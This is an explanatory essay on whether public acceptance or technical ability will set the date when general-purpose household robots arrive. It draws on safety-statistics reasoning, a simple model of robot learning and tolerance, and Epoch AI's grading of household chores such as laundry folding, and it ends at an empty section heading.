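# Household robots: does public acceptance or technical ability set the date of their arrival?

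## The claim and the positions around it

A general-purpose household robot does many different physical chores in an ordinary home, such as clearing a table, loading a washing machine and making a bed. Engineers have had far more success with robot vacuums, which do one job. In *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Henny Admoni said that most of the companies that set out to make a robot for everyday chores no longer exist.

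New companies now make machines good enough that people argue about when household robots will arrive. Some roboticists and commentators think this will happen only when people, regulators and insurers accept the robots, which may be well after the machines can do the work. Others think the robots lack the skill, or that small errors matter less in homes, so robots can start there early and improve. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, wrote that robots raise questions "much more social and political than technological", but in the same passage complained of a wide gap between what has been promised of robots and what they have achieved.

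### What counts as arrival

People who disagree about the date often have different events in mind.

The earliest milestone is first sale, which has more or less happened. The robotics company 1X takes pre-orders for a humanoid called NEO, and its *NEO Home Robot* page gives 2026 as the year when the first orders ship to homes. Early access costs $20,000, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company's factory in Hayward, California, is in production and that 1X aims to reach its first private customers by the end of the year. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, described a cheaper robot from a San Francisco startup, priced at $1,688. Households can also rent a robot's labour without buying the robot. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid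 robot clean your home* (2026) covered a humanoid cleaning service that charges €26 an hour and has a waiting list.

Unsupervised work in a home, with nobody steering the robot or standing by to rescue it, is a harder test. Buying a NEO does not guarantee this. The Robot Report explained that when NEO cannot yet do a chore, its owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, admired NEO's hands, which can sense touch and control how hard they grip, but judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

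Common ownership comes last: general-purpose robots in a large share of ordinary homes, as washing machines are now. No agreed percentage marks the point.

Forecasts that look alike can refer to different events on this scale. In the September 2025 podcast interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate for a robot that can run a house by itself was five years. A November 2026 feature in the overseas edition of the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily*, *居家机器人，何时进家门？* ("When will home robots come through the door?"), reported an industry view of three to five years for robots that patrol the home, fetch things, do simple tidying or give older people non-medical help. The two forecasts give nearly the same date, but the second is for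 a much less capable robot.

The argument about acceptance matters most for unsupervised work. The first sale requires only one enthusiastic buyer, and common ownership depends heavily on price.

### Capability, acceptance and the limit that binds

Technical capability is what a robot can do, measured by its success rate, speed and performance in homes it has not seen before. The Californian company Figure tested its humanoids on making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms in 30 unfamiliar homes, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. So capability is rising fast, but a household that relied on the better robot would still find a large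 share of its chores unfinished.

Deployment acceptance is the willingness of buyers, other people in the home, regulators, courts and insurers to let a robot operate. A grandmother who shuts the robot out of her bedroom because it has cameras is withholding acceptance, and she would still object if it made beds perfectly. An insurer that will not cover a flood caused by a robot leaving a tap running is also withholding acceptance.

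Safety involves both technical ability and public acceptance. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, imagined general-purpose robots serving a care home in 2036 and wrote that such a future "will remain a fiction without robotics safety". Keeping a robot from spilling hot coffee on a resident takes technical ability, but the care home's insurer also has to believe that it won't, and the insurer may take longer to convince than the engineers.

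A binding constraint is the limit that sets the date, so easing any other limit would not bring arrival forward. At a trade fair in Wuzhen, China, in November 2026, a visitor with back pain tried a massage robot, found the pressure just right and felt some relief. But the visitor told a reporter for the *People's Daily* overseas edition that the robot was too expensive and that they would have to wait for a lower price before buying one. Price was the binding constraint for this customer, because neither a better massage nor a safety certificate would have led to a sale.

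The massage robot also shows that framing the debate as skill against acceptance leaves out cost, which is a separate limit. Liu Shaoshan, who directs the embodied-intelligence centre at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, named four hurdles in the same feature: intelligence, dependable safety, cost and social trust. A capable robot may fail to sell at $20,000 because it costs too much.

The last term, the long tail, refers to the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to cause most of the remaining failures or objections. Suppose a thousand different oddities can occur in a home, each with a one in 10,000 chance of turning up on a given day. Any particular oddity then appears about once in 27 years, yet the robot encounters one of them roughly every ten days. An ASME article describes a friend of its writer who loved her Roomba robot vacuum for most of a year, until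 it ran into a mess the cat had left on the floor and ruined a carpet. She got rid of it immediately, so one rare technical failure also ended her acceptance of the robot.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that after robots become able to do the chores, some time passes before households accept them working alone. The strong form is that public acceptance sets the date of their arrival.

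The weak and strong forms of the claim differ if robots become skilled sooner than expected. Let C be the date when robots can do the work and T the date when they do it unsupervised in homes. In the weak form, T = C + d, where d is a positive delay, so if engineers reach C two years early, T also comes two years early. Acceptance is the binding constraint only in the strong form, where T = A and A is the date of acceptance. Reaching C two years early then doesn't change T, because trust, rules and insurance develop at their own pace.

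The weak form would be less plausible if households, regulators and insurers let a robot work alone almost as soon as tests showed that it could, or even before. Today's pre-orders and waiting lists are slight evidence of this, since people are paying for machines that cannot yet work alone. But these buyers are few and self-selected, so their orders are poor evidence of how a reluctant spouse, a landlord or an insurer would act.

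Two observations would count against the strong form of the claim. The first is that robots still fail too often to work unsupervised in a place where buyers are keen, the law permits the robots and insurers cover them. The second is that robots start doing each chore alone, whether laundry or dishes, within months of getting good at it, because skill would then be setting the pace.

The strong form predicts that households will reject robots that can do the work. This is hard to test at present because, at a 56% success rate, no such robots exist. The strong form also assumes that acceptance is independent of technical ability, which is doubtful, since people may come to accept robots largely by watching them succeed. If so, much of the strong form is the same as the weak one.

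### Why everyone talks about cars

Driverless cars are the standard comparison because they are the nearest precedent for a machine that acts by itself and can hurt people who never agreed to have it around. They also have to handle many rare situations, and engineers showed working demonstrations more than a decade before companies offered a paid service. Patel raised the worry with Levine that a good robot demonstration might come in five years, and that another ten might then pass before there was a robot equivalent of today's driverless taxis.

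The cars support the claim about acceptance if a lack of permission and trust held them back during that decade, but if they were still not skilled enough, they are a precedent for people who think robots lack skill. Homes also differ from roads. Siddharth Srivastava, a roboticist at Arizona State University, told ASME that traffic rules limit what other road users may do, whereas a home has no lanes or traffic lights, only unpredictable people and objects unique to each household. However, a robot that drops a towel does less harm than a car that hits someone.

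### Four positions

Jason Corso, a professor of AI and engineering at the University of Michigan, holds that acceptance matters as much as technical ability. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Corso (2026) argued that robots must be safe and reliable, and that their makers "also have to convince us to trust them". He asks for safe and efficient operation 99.999% of the time, because one error could mean a burner left on or a missed pill. Taken literally, that standard allows about five minutes of failure in a year of continuous work.

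Corso's best illustration is the passenger elevator. Human operators stayed on board even after a ride had become as easy as pushing a button, because passengers did not trust the machine without them. This example supports the weak form of the claim, though Corso gives no dates, so it is unclear how long the delay lasted. He concedes that the same remedy would not suit household robots, since few people want another human in the house, although 1X's remote operators are in effect an attempt at it. He also does not say that acceptance sets the date. In his view, the hardest problem is how to gather the data that robots need to learn from while protecting the privacy of the families who supply it, which is partly a matter of technical ability and partly one of acceptance.

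Matthias Plappert, a machine-learning researcher who worked on OpenAI's robot hand, argued in 2026 that homes are harder for robots than roads are for driverless cars, and that technical ability limits how soon household robots arrive. If he is right, they will probably take longer than the decade driverless cars needed.

Some companies act as though they agree. Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of a Chinese robotics firm, told a forum at Wuzhen that robots will end up in homes but should not start there, and recommended hotels and apartments first. Wu Yuhan, whose company makes a pair of robots that spread a quilt together, described a similar plan to the *People's Daily* overseas edition, starting with hotels, laundries and care facilities. This is decent evidence that people who build robots consider homes the hardest market technically, though they could also prefer hotels because it is easier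 to collect data there without filming families at home.

Levine is more hopeful, arguing that robots can start early in homes and learn quickly there. A robot can begin with a narrow job, and a badly folded T-shirt is a mistake it can notice, correct and learn from. *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), a *People's Daily* commentary that urges patience with home robots, disputes this premise, holding that household tasks often leave little room for error. Even bringing someone a glass of water involves recognising it, grasping it, steering around obstacles and handing it over, and a slip at any stage could injure someone. Yet its advice is close to Levine's, which is to start with one glass of water and one folded garment and build up from there.

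The oldest of the four arguments comes from *Toward Acceptable Domestic Robots* (2009), by Young, Hawkins and colleagues at the universities of Calgary and Tokyo. They defined a domestic robot as a machine that is designed to work with people in their personal and public spaces, has a changing physical presence there, and can interpret its surroundings and act on them. This definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum. They argued that people will not come to accept such machines in the way they accepted earlier household technology. Unlike a personal computer, which stays where its owner puts it and waits for someone to use it, a robot moves through shared rooms, sometimes unexpectedly, and people respond to it somewhat as they respond to a living thing. Young and colleagues therefore expected "an especially complex socialization process", in which people's beliefs about a robot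 can matter more than the facts, and they thought fear for safety might outweigh every benefit.

They compared the Roomba to a kitten, which its owner can pick up if it misbehaves. They compared RI-MAN, a Japanese prototype meant to lift and carry people who need help, to a large trained animal, which people can learn to trust while still worrying that its training will fail. If the comparison is right, acceptance does not follow automatically from skill, because a robot strong enough to be really useful is also harder to accept. Progress on C could therefore push A further away.

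Young and colleagues also drew on a study of personal computers in more than 700 American households. Of those who said they intended to get a computer, only 45% had done so six months later. Surveys in which most people say they would welcome a robot, and waiting lists for one, probably overstate how many people will get one by a similar margin.

Young and colleagues' argument is limited because it relies on general models of how people adopt technology, assumes a North American household, and predates any general-purpose robot that a family could buy. They call socialization one of the most important barriers, but they don't say that it determines when household robots will arrive. Still, they suspected that people may have "zero tolerance" for robots that break plates or flood the floor. This conflicts directly with Levine's example of dishes as something a learner can be allowed to break,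 as a parent might let a child wash up alone. Neither view was based on an experiment with a general-purpose robot in a real kitchen.

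## Why mistakes, proof of safety and permission depend on each other

Levine disagrees with Young's group about whether households will tolerate a robot that breaks plates. The answer matters because only robots that people have already let into their homes can produce the experience engineers use to improve them and the safety record insurers and regulators use to judge them. Skill, proof of safety and permission therefore each depend partly on the others, and how long they take depends on how serious the mistakes are.

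### Learning to wash up and learning to drive

Levine, talking to Patel, contrasted a child washing dishes alone with a teenager learning to drive. A parent might accept a few broken dishes, but no sensible parent would let the teenager learn to drive alone, even though a 16-year-old has had years to learn how the world works.

In this argument, a company first picks a job narrow enough for a robot to do usefully now, such as making coffee. The robot does the job for real customers and makes some mistakes. Most of these are as easy to see as the badly folded T-shirt, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. The robot or a person nearby corrects the mistake, which finishes the job and provides an example of what to avoid next time. As the robot improves, the company widens the job, from making coffee towards running the coffee shop.

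Roboticists call this loop a data flywheel. Robots in use produce experience, which improves the robots, and better robots get used more. Levine therefore cares less about when a household robot will be finished than about when the flywheel starts. In September 2025 he hoped a robot would be doing a useful job for real customers within a year or two.

Driving cannot be learned by trial and error alone, because a crash at a misjudged junction cannot be undone. Someone has to sit beside the learner, ready to brake.

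Levine accepts that some housework is dangerous too, and for those tasks he relies on common sense. By this he means reasonable guesses about what might happen, without making the mistake first. Models trained on large amounts of text and images can now make such guesses. If someone shows a model a sign warning of a slippery floor and asks what will happen to a robot that walks across, it will give a sensible answer. Levine said no driverless car in 2009 could have done that.

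Patel worried that robots would repeat the slow course of driverless cars, partly because of what he had seen himself. Google began its project in 2009, and he remembered watching demonstrations as a teenager in which a car drove to Taco Bell and back. Levine replied that the cars of that period could not perceive their surroundings well. Engineers could tune a system to give an excellent demonstration, but it then struggled in new places. Today's systems cope with new places far better. He conceded that this only makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009. It does not make robots easier than cars, and he thinks handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving. His remaining reason to expect robots to avoid that slow course, which applies to homes in particular, is that mistakes there have minor consequences.

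Patel also pointed out that companies had already deployed language models widely, yet no obvious flywheel had taught the models every job through use. Levine thought one was already running but relied on people, since company staff study how a model behaves in use and then adjust it. This is a fair reply, but it means that use doesn't improve a model's skill unless somebody works out which lessons to draw.

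Patel's last worry was the many less common skills a job requires. A barista also restocks the shelves and fixes the machine, and engineers might have to collect thousands of examples of each such task. Levine expects robots to combine skills they already have. One of his company's laundry robots once picked up two T-shirts by accident, found the second in its way and threw it back in the bin, though nobody had planned for this. When the researchers tried to reproduce the behavior, the robot did it every time. This is encouraging, but handling a stray shirt is similar to folding one, and a household robot would have to do tasks much less like those it has learned.

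### A hundred errors a day

Rachman and colleagues calculated that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day, which they said could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. At 99.99%, the same robot makes one mistake a day, and at the 99.999% that Corso asks for, it makes one every ten days.

Errors also add up within a single chore. Suppose a chore takes 58 movements and any uncorrected error spoils it. A robot that gets 99% of its movements right finishes the chore 0.99^58 of the time, or about 56%. (The 58 is chosen to match the success rate that Figure's humanoids reached in unfamiliar homes.) If the robot notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, it slips just as often but finishes the chore 94% of the time. Correcting mistakes therefore makes a robot more useful immediately, before it has learned anything from them.

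A recoverable mistake is an error that someone can see and put right with little time and effort, but it still takes some. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measured how much time mistakes took for a robot that practised with cubes and had nobody to reset the scene after each attempt. The study compared two rules for dealing with failed attempts. Under the better one, the robot succeeded on 79% of attempts, and failures took up 20% of its time. Returning to its starting position and checking the result took another 26%.

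The robot also needed human time. Under the other rule, people spent about ten seconds helping for every success, mostly because the robot had knocked cubes out of reach, and one repair took 130 seconds. In a home, the person fetching the cube is the customer, who bought the robot to save time. A retry straight after a failure seemed no less likely to succeed than any other attempt, although the researchers had too few cases to be sure. That result favours Levine, because a robot cannot learn efficiently by trying again if each failure spoils the next try.

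When a robot drops a cube, the worst that happens is that the cube rolls away. A severe mistake is one that nobody can easily put right, such as a fall on a child or a fire from a pan left on the stove. The movement that causes it may be no clumsier than a harmless one. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot's arm can keep well clear of the pitcher and still pull it to the floor by the cord.

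Tsai and colleagues at Berkeley also stress that a robot cannot reset the physical world. A robot that gives up on delivering a hot drink still has to put it somewhere safe. They describe another error that stays hidden. A robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and a new request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. If its records list the cloth as clean when someone later asks it to wipe a pale chair, it will spread paint on the chair. These are thought experiments, but the cloth example is a real difficulty for Levine's loop, which relies on mistakes being easy to spot when they happen.

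### How many clean hours prove a robot safe

A parent or an insurer mostly wants to know how often a robot makes severe mistakes. The simplest evidence is a long period of operation without one, and a short derivation gives the required length.

Let p be the chance of a severe accident in any one hour, and assume that all hours are alike and independent. The chance of getting through n hours without an accident is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record over many hours would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, so the largest p that still fits a clean record is the one for which

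(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n hours without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. After 300 such hours, for example, the rate is probably below one failure per 100 hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

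The same test takes far fewer miles for more common harms: 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The 100 cars could drive either distance in a month or two. A stricter test would have to show that self-driving cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. That would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone.

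The same reasoning works for homes, once someone chooses a target. Suppose, for illustration, that people would accept one serious injury per 10 million robot-hours, a rate no regulator has set. A robot that works four hours a day runs for 1,460 hours a year, so a million robots would seriously injure about 146 people a year at that rate. The table gives the clean hours needed for this target and three others, which are also assumptions.

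| Harm | Assumed acceptable rate | Clean hours needed | 100 robots, 4 hours a day | 10,000 robots, 4 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage worth an insurance claim | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 75 days | under a day |
| Minor injury | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | about 21 years | 75 days |
| Serious injury | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | about 205 years | 750 days |
| Death | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | about 2,050 years | about 21 years |

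A small trial can therefore show whether a robot wrecks the furniture, but a company would need thousands of robots in homes for two years to find out whether the robot will badly hurt someone.

A trial of 30 million hours is enough only if the robot causes no serious injuries. A robot that exactly met the target would cause three on average in that time, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a robot ten times safer than the target would have about a one in four chance of causing at least one. One injury would not prove the robot unsafe, but it would raise the hours needed from 30 million to about 47 million.

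Making fewer errors can provide only a small part of the safety the target requires. If a robot makes 10,000 movements in its four-hour day, one serious injury per 10 million hours is one per 25 billion movements. To meet that target, no more than one error in 250 million can cause a serious injury at 99% success, or one in 2.5 million at 99.99%. Nearly all the safety has to come from making errors harmless, with light arms, slow movements and a ban on carrying boiling water, and each of these makes the robot less useful.

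A company needs about 10,000 robots in homes to produce evidence that they are safe, but an insurer may want that evidence before covering them. Kalra and Paddock described the same problem for self-driving cars. They suggested pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, along with regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in.

Driverless taxis avoided this circular dependence in a different way. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. Waymo reports roughly three crashes involving serious injury or death over that distance, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers. RAND's figure concerns deaths alone, so the two results aren't the same test, but the reduction is far too large to be chance. Waymo uses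 this record to check safety after the fact. Before releasing a version of its software, it decides whether the cars are ready using a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results. The cars were therefore allowed to carry passengers long before they had built up this record.

That precedent suggests that insurers and regulators can accept something short of proof. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police write crash reports and states estimate how far people drive. But there are no similar records of kettle scalds or of the hours people spend emptying dishwashers, so it is harder to say what accident rate a household robot has to beat.

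### A model of the loop

A simple model shows how skill and acceptance can hold each other back. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from measurements. Let e be the share of chores that a robot gets wrong and N the total hours that all robots of its kind have worked. Assume that error falls with experience according to

e = e0 × (N/N0)^(−b),

where e0 is the error rate after N0 hours and b measures how fast the robots learn. With b = 0.3, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten times the experience. Cutting it to a tenth takes more than 2,000 times the experience. If b were 0.5, halving would take only four times as much, so a great deal depends on a number that nobody yet knows for household work. (The experiments on robots that learn from their mistakes bear on it.)

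Next, assume that the number of robots in homes doubles every year as long as the error rate e stays below what people tolerate. If e is higher, the company runs only its 100 test robots. The robots start with a million hours of experience and a 10% error rate, and each works four hours a day.

If people tolerate errors in 12% of chores, the robots are already good enough, so the fleet doubles each year and the error rate falls to 5% in about six years. If people tolerate only 5%, the fleet never grows. With the same robots and the same learning rate, the 100 test robots then need about 62 years to collect the experience that would bring the error rate down to 5%.

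A severe accident would delay progress further. In the case where people tolerate a 12% error rate, suppose a robot badly injures someone at the end of the third year, and the company withdraws all but 100 robots before it starts growing again. Reaching 5% then takes nearly nine years instead of six. The delay is much longer if the accident also lowers the error rate people tolerate to 6%. The robots' error rate is about 8% at the time of the accident, which is better than when they went on sale but no longer good enough, and the remaining 100 robots would need about 24 years to reach 6%. Something like this happened to Cruise's driverless taxis, though a company can usually find ways to improve its robots other than waiting for a tiny fleet to gather hours.

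Skill is the binding constraint in this model when the error rate is so high that no plausible household would accept it. If a robot floods the kitchen every month, a more relaxed public would make no difference. Acceptance is the binding constraint when the error rate is low enough for everyday use but something else limits the fleet. For example, an insurer may want 30 million clean hours first, however few chores the robots get wrong.

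Between these extremes, neither technical ability nor public acceptance alone sets the date. With a 10% error rate and 5% tolerance, the fleet will start growing if engineers halve the error rate or if people accept twice as much error. In the model, the date when robots become skilled depends on how many robots people have let into their homes, and that number depends on how skilled the robots are. This is a problem for the strong form of the claim, which treats acceptance as independent of skill.

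Levine's proposal makes sense in these terms, because error and tolerance differ from chore to chore. People will forgive a badly folded towel but not a dropped baby. If a company starts with towels, error is already below tolerance and the fleet can grow. But N should count only relevant experience, and a million hours of folding towels may teach a robot little about cooking.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a more serious version of this model for cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves ran 500 scenarios in which cars improve faster the more miles they drive. In one example, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the cars save 580,000 by then. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every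 scenario.

Kalra warned, however, that a backlash against a single crash, even by a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best policy probably lay somewhere between releasing the cars as soon as they beat the average driver and waiting for near-perfection. Such a crash corresponds to the accident in the household model. The case for early release is also weaker in homes. Driverless cars replace human drivers, who killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016, so a slightly better driver saves lives from the first day. Few people die doing chores such as folding laundry, so the main benefit to weigh against injuries from a household robot that is still learning is the time it saves, except perhaps where it helps frail people who would otherwise fall or go without care.

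### Whether cheap mistakes teach robots to avoid severe ones

The model treats all errors alike, which makes Levine's argument look stronger than it is. His loop depends on frequent, minor mistakes, while insurers worry about rare, terrible ones. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the long tail of problems that held back driverless cars to the rarity of dangerous events and the huge variety of driving situations. A learning system needs examples, and a reasonably safe one produces hardly any examples of disaster.

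Household robots would have the same problem. At one serious injury per 10 million hours, a fleet of 10,000 robots working four hours a day would cause one about every 250 days, and a fleet of 100 would cause one about every 68 years. Engineers could study each accident closely, but there would be too few to train a robot on.

A robot can learn something about severe mistakes from minor ones when both have the same cause. A robot that learns to hold wet mugs will drop fewer mugs of boiling tea. But it could wash a million mugs without learning that a lamp cord can pull a pitcher off a table, because that danger comes from how the objects are connected, not from the robot's grip.

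Levine would answer that common sense can let a robot avoid such mistakes without making them first, and there is some evidence on his side. Tsai and colleagues describe a safety filter that interprets what a robot arm is carrying and what is around it. In physical experiments, the filter restricted the arm's movements differently for a cup of water and a dry sponge, and it stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

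The same review describes 30 trials of a four-legged robot that worked out safety rules from its camera images. The robot reliably obeyed the boundaries it drew, and the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the safe boundary in the wrong place. This kind of common sense therefore removes many dangers, but more practice at ordinary chores is unlikely to expose the ones it misses.

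Tsai and colleagues also point out that a more capable robot can cause more kinds of harm. For example, a clothes-folding robot that learns to cook becomes able to start a kitchen fire. When a company widens a robot's job, as Levine recommends, minor mistakes may keep getting rarer while severe ones become more common. A good record at the old job would then be poor evidence of safety in the new one, so the count of hours without a severe mistake should start again, at least for the new dangers.

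### Evidence from outside the home

This mutual dependence would matter much less if engineers could get experience and proof of safety without putting robots in homes. Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* proposes starting in factories and warehouses. Agility's humanoid, Digit, moves containers, and the company has robots at Schaeffler and Toyota. Its robots sometimes fall, which the company considers acceptable inside a work cell, where barriers keep people out, but not in a home. It plans to learn from these deployments and from simulations before entering homes. It also says that a robot that works 95% of the time is not good enough, and that outside parties should validate the statistical risk of injury.

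Agility sells factory robots, so this plan suits its business, but the argument about falls is sound. Years of factory work could show how often motors fail or a robot loses its balance, and a company could collect those hours without putting children at risk. Factory data will not replace household data, though. Stacking containers, for example, will not teach a robot to notice a cord around a pitcher. Agility itself says that robots need far more data, specific to each action they will perform, and that homes demand a much wider range of tasks than factories.

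Safety engineers can avoid waiting for accident data by estimating the rate of dangerous failures per hour from the reliability of a machine's parts. This works well for many industrial machines, because a fault can trigger a very reliable switch that cuts the power, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that this rate could not yet be calculated for the whole chain, from detecting a danger to stopping the robot, because a humanoid has no equivalent of that switch.

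They did show that their humanoid could stop safely when it lost communication. They cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. That is a good result, but by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, 12 successes in 12 trials rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

Engineers can also replay a system's errors in simulation. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) studies a robot that predicts where a nearby person will move and stays out of the way. The paper splits the rate of dangerous failures per hour into three factors: the number of predictions per hour, the chance that a prediction is wrong, and the chance that a wrong prediction leads to dangerous contact. The researchers measured how often predictions were wrong on test data, then replayed the wrong ones in simulation,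 with the person at random positions around the robot, to see how often contact followed.

Wrong predictions are much more common than injuries, so engineers can study many of them without hurting anyone. Suppose a robot makes ten predictions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one in a million is wrong. To meet the target of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, no more than one wrong prediction in 360,000 may end in dangerous contact. A computer can run enough replays to check this in far less than 205 years.

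The answer depends on where the simulated person stands, and the researchers say the positions should match real use. In a factory, engineers can estimate these positions fairly well, since trained staff work at known stations. For a home, they would need to know how often a toddler crawls up behind a robot carrying a hot pan, which they can learn only by watching homes.

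## What robots can do in homes, and when experts expect more

Engineers know much more about how often robots finish chores in unfamiliar homes than about how often they would hurt someone there. Most published completion rates are poor. This supports the simplest explanation for why families don't have general-purpose robots, which is that the robots still can't do the housework. Laundry became a partial exception during 2026.

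### How Epoch AI graded the chores

In March 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, reviewed the evidence on what robots can do. It chose specific tasks in industry, the home and navigation, and looked for the robot that did each one best, whether a humanoid, a single arm or a machine on wheels. It excluded robots that followed a script or had a human operator. For each task, Epoch looked at how often the robot succeeded, how fast it worked compared with a person, what it cost, and whether the skill transferred to unfamiliar places and objects.

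Epoch then gave each task one of five grades:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and nobody has proved the core abilities even in a controlled setting.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints, and the task is not close to working in the real world.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability, so a company could consider using them.
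- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or for a narrow range of work.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, meet the field's safety and quality standards, and have proven economic value.

No household chore reached the top two grades, but warehouse picking did, because a company can arrange a warehouse around its robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, handles items from books to bags of Skittles at close to human speed, in an area that people stay out of.

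| Chore | Epoch's grade, March 2026 | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts, towels and jeans, and 50 unfamiliar items in a new home | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put clothes in baskets and made beds in new homes | Reliable success on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen after a meal | Significant limits in lab | Loaded dishwashers, wiped counters, scrubbed a greasy pan | One robot doing the whole job |
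| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Dropped a bag into an outdoor bin; carried one out of a building by elevator | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured from a watering can, partly onto leaves and the floor | New plants and pots |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat that people had already cut; made an omelet | Complete recipes such as pasta, and learning new ones |

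Robots nearly earned the next grade for kitchen work. One of Figure's humanoids could load and unload a dishwasher, add detergent and start the wash only about 40% more slowly than a person, though it handled no forks or knives. Robots from Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, could clean items and countertops, sometimes in homes not in their training data. No robot had combined the dishwasher and cleaning skills.

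Cooking ranked lowest partly because Epoch set a hard test, in which the robot has to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. Cooking mistakes are also harder to undo than laundry mistakes, since a robot can refold a shirt but can't reverse overcooking.

Epoch considered the main obstacle to be transfer, which is a robot's ability to use its skills on new objects or in a rearranged room. A family that buys a new duvet or moves the sofa will not want to retrain its robot. Epoch was less concerned about speed. Robots took two to ten times as long as people to do most chores, but that hardly matters if they work while everyone is out.

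Epoch also estimated that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at around $20,000. American households pay a professional cleaner about $175 a visit on average, so a family with weekly visits would recover the price in a little over two years. This is the simplest form of the rival explanation, that only technical ability is holding household robots back. But Epoch's estimate covers only buyers, not insurers, landlords or other people in the home.

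### Laundry, garment by garment

How well a robot folds laundry depends heavily on the item. In Epoch's review, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans, and they could fold a shirt only if somebody had buttoned it first. A robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

The most reliable folding happened outside homes. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* (Nikitas, 2026), a Greek news article, described a similar run by the French company Gobano Robotics, whose robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without help and succeeded 99.5% of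 the time. These runs show that robots can keep folding for a whole day, but they involved only towels and napkins, which are rectangular.

Home laundry varies widely. The Californian startup Sunday makes a wheeled household robot called Memo. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026) reports that Memo folded and stacked the garment in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%, in homes that were new to the robot and where the company had collected no data beforehand.

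Memo folded all 98 pairs of shorts, all 46 polo shirts and all 164 long-sleeved tops. It succeeded with 99.0% of T-shirts, 98.8% of pants, 96.3% of leggings and 94.7% of blouses, though the blouse figure reflects one failure in only 19 attempts. Sunday left out socks, bras and underwear, saying that people usually pair, sort or hang them. Its list of garments also did not include bedsheets, which Epoch counted as basic laundry.

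Most of the folds were also neat. Sunday's graders gave 98.3% of the finished garments at least four stars out of five, taking off one star for each kind of flaw, such as a sleeve that stuck out by more than two inches. The median garment took 2 minutes 13 seconds to fold. Some of this slowness is deliberate, since Sunday trains Memo to move at half a person's natural pace for most tasks, partly because that feels safer to the people around it.

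### Familiar rooms and strange ones

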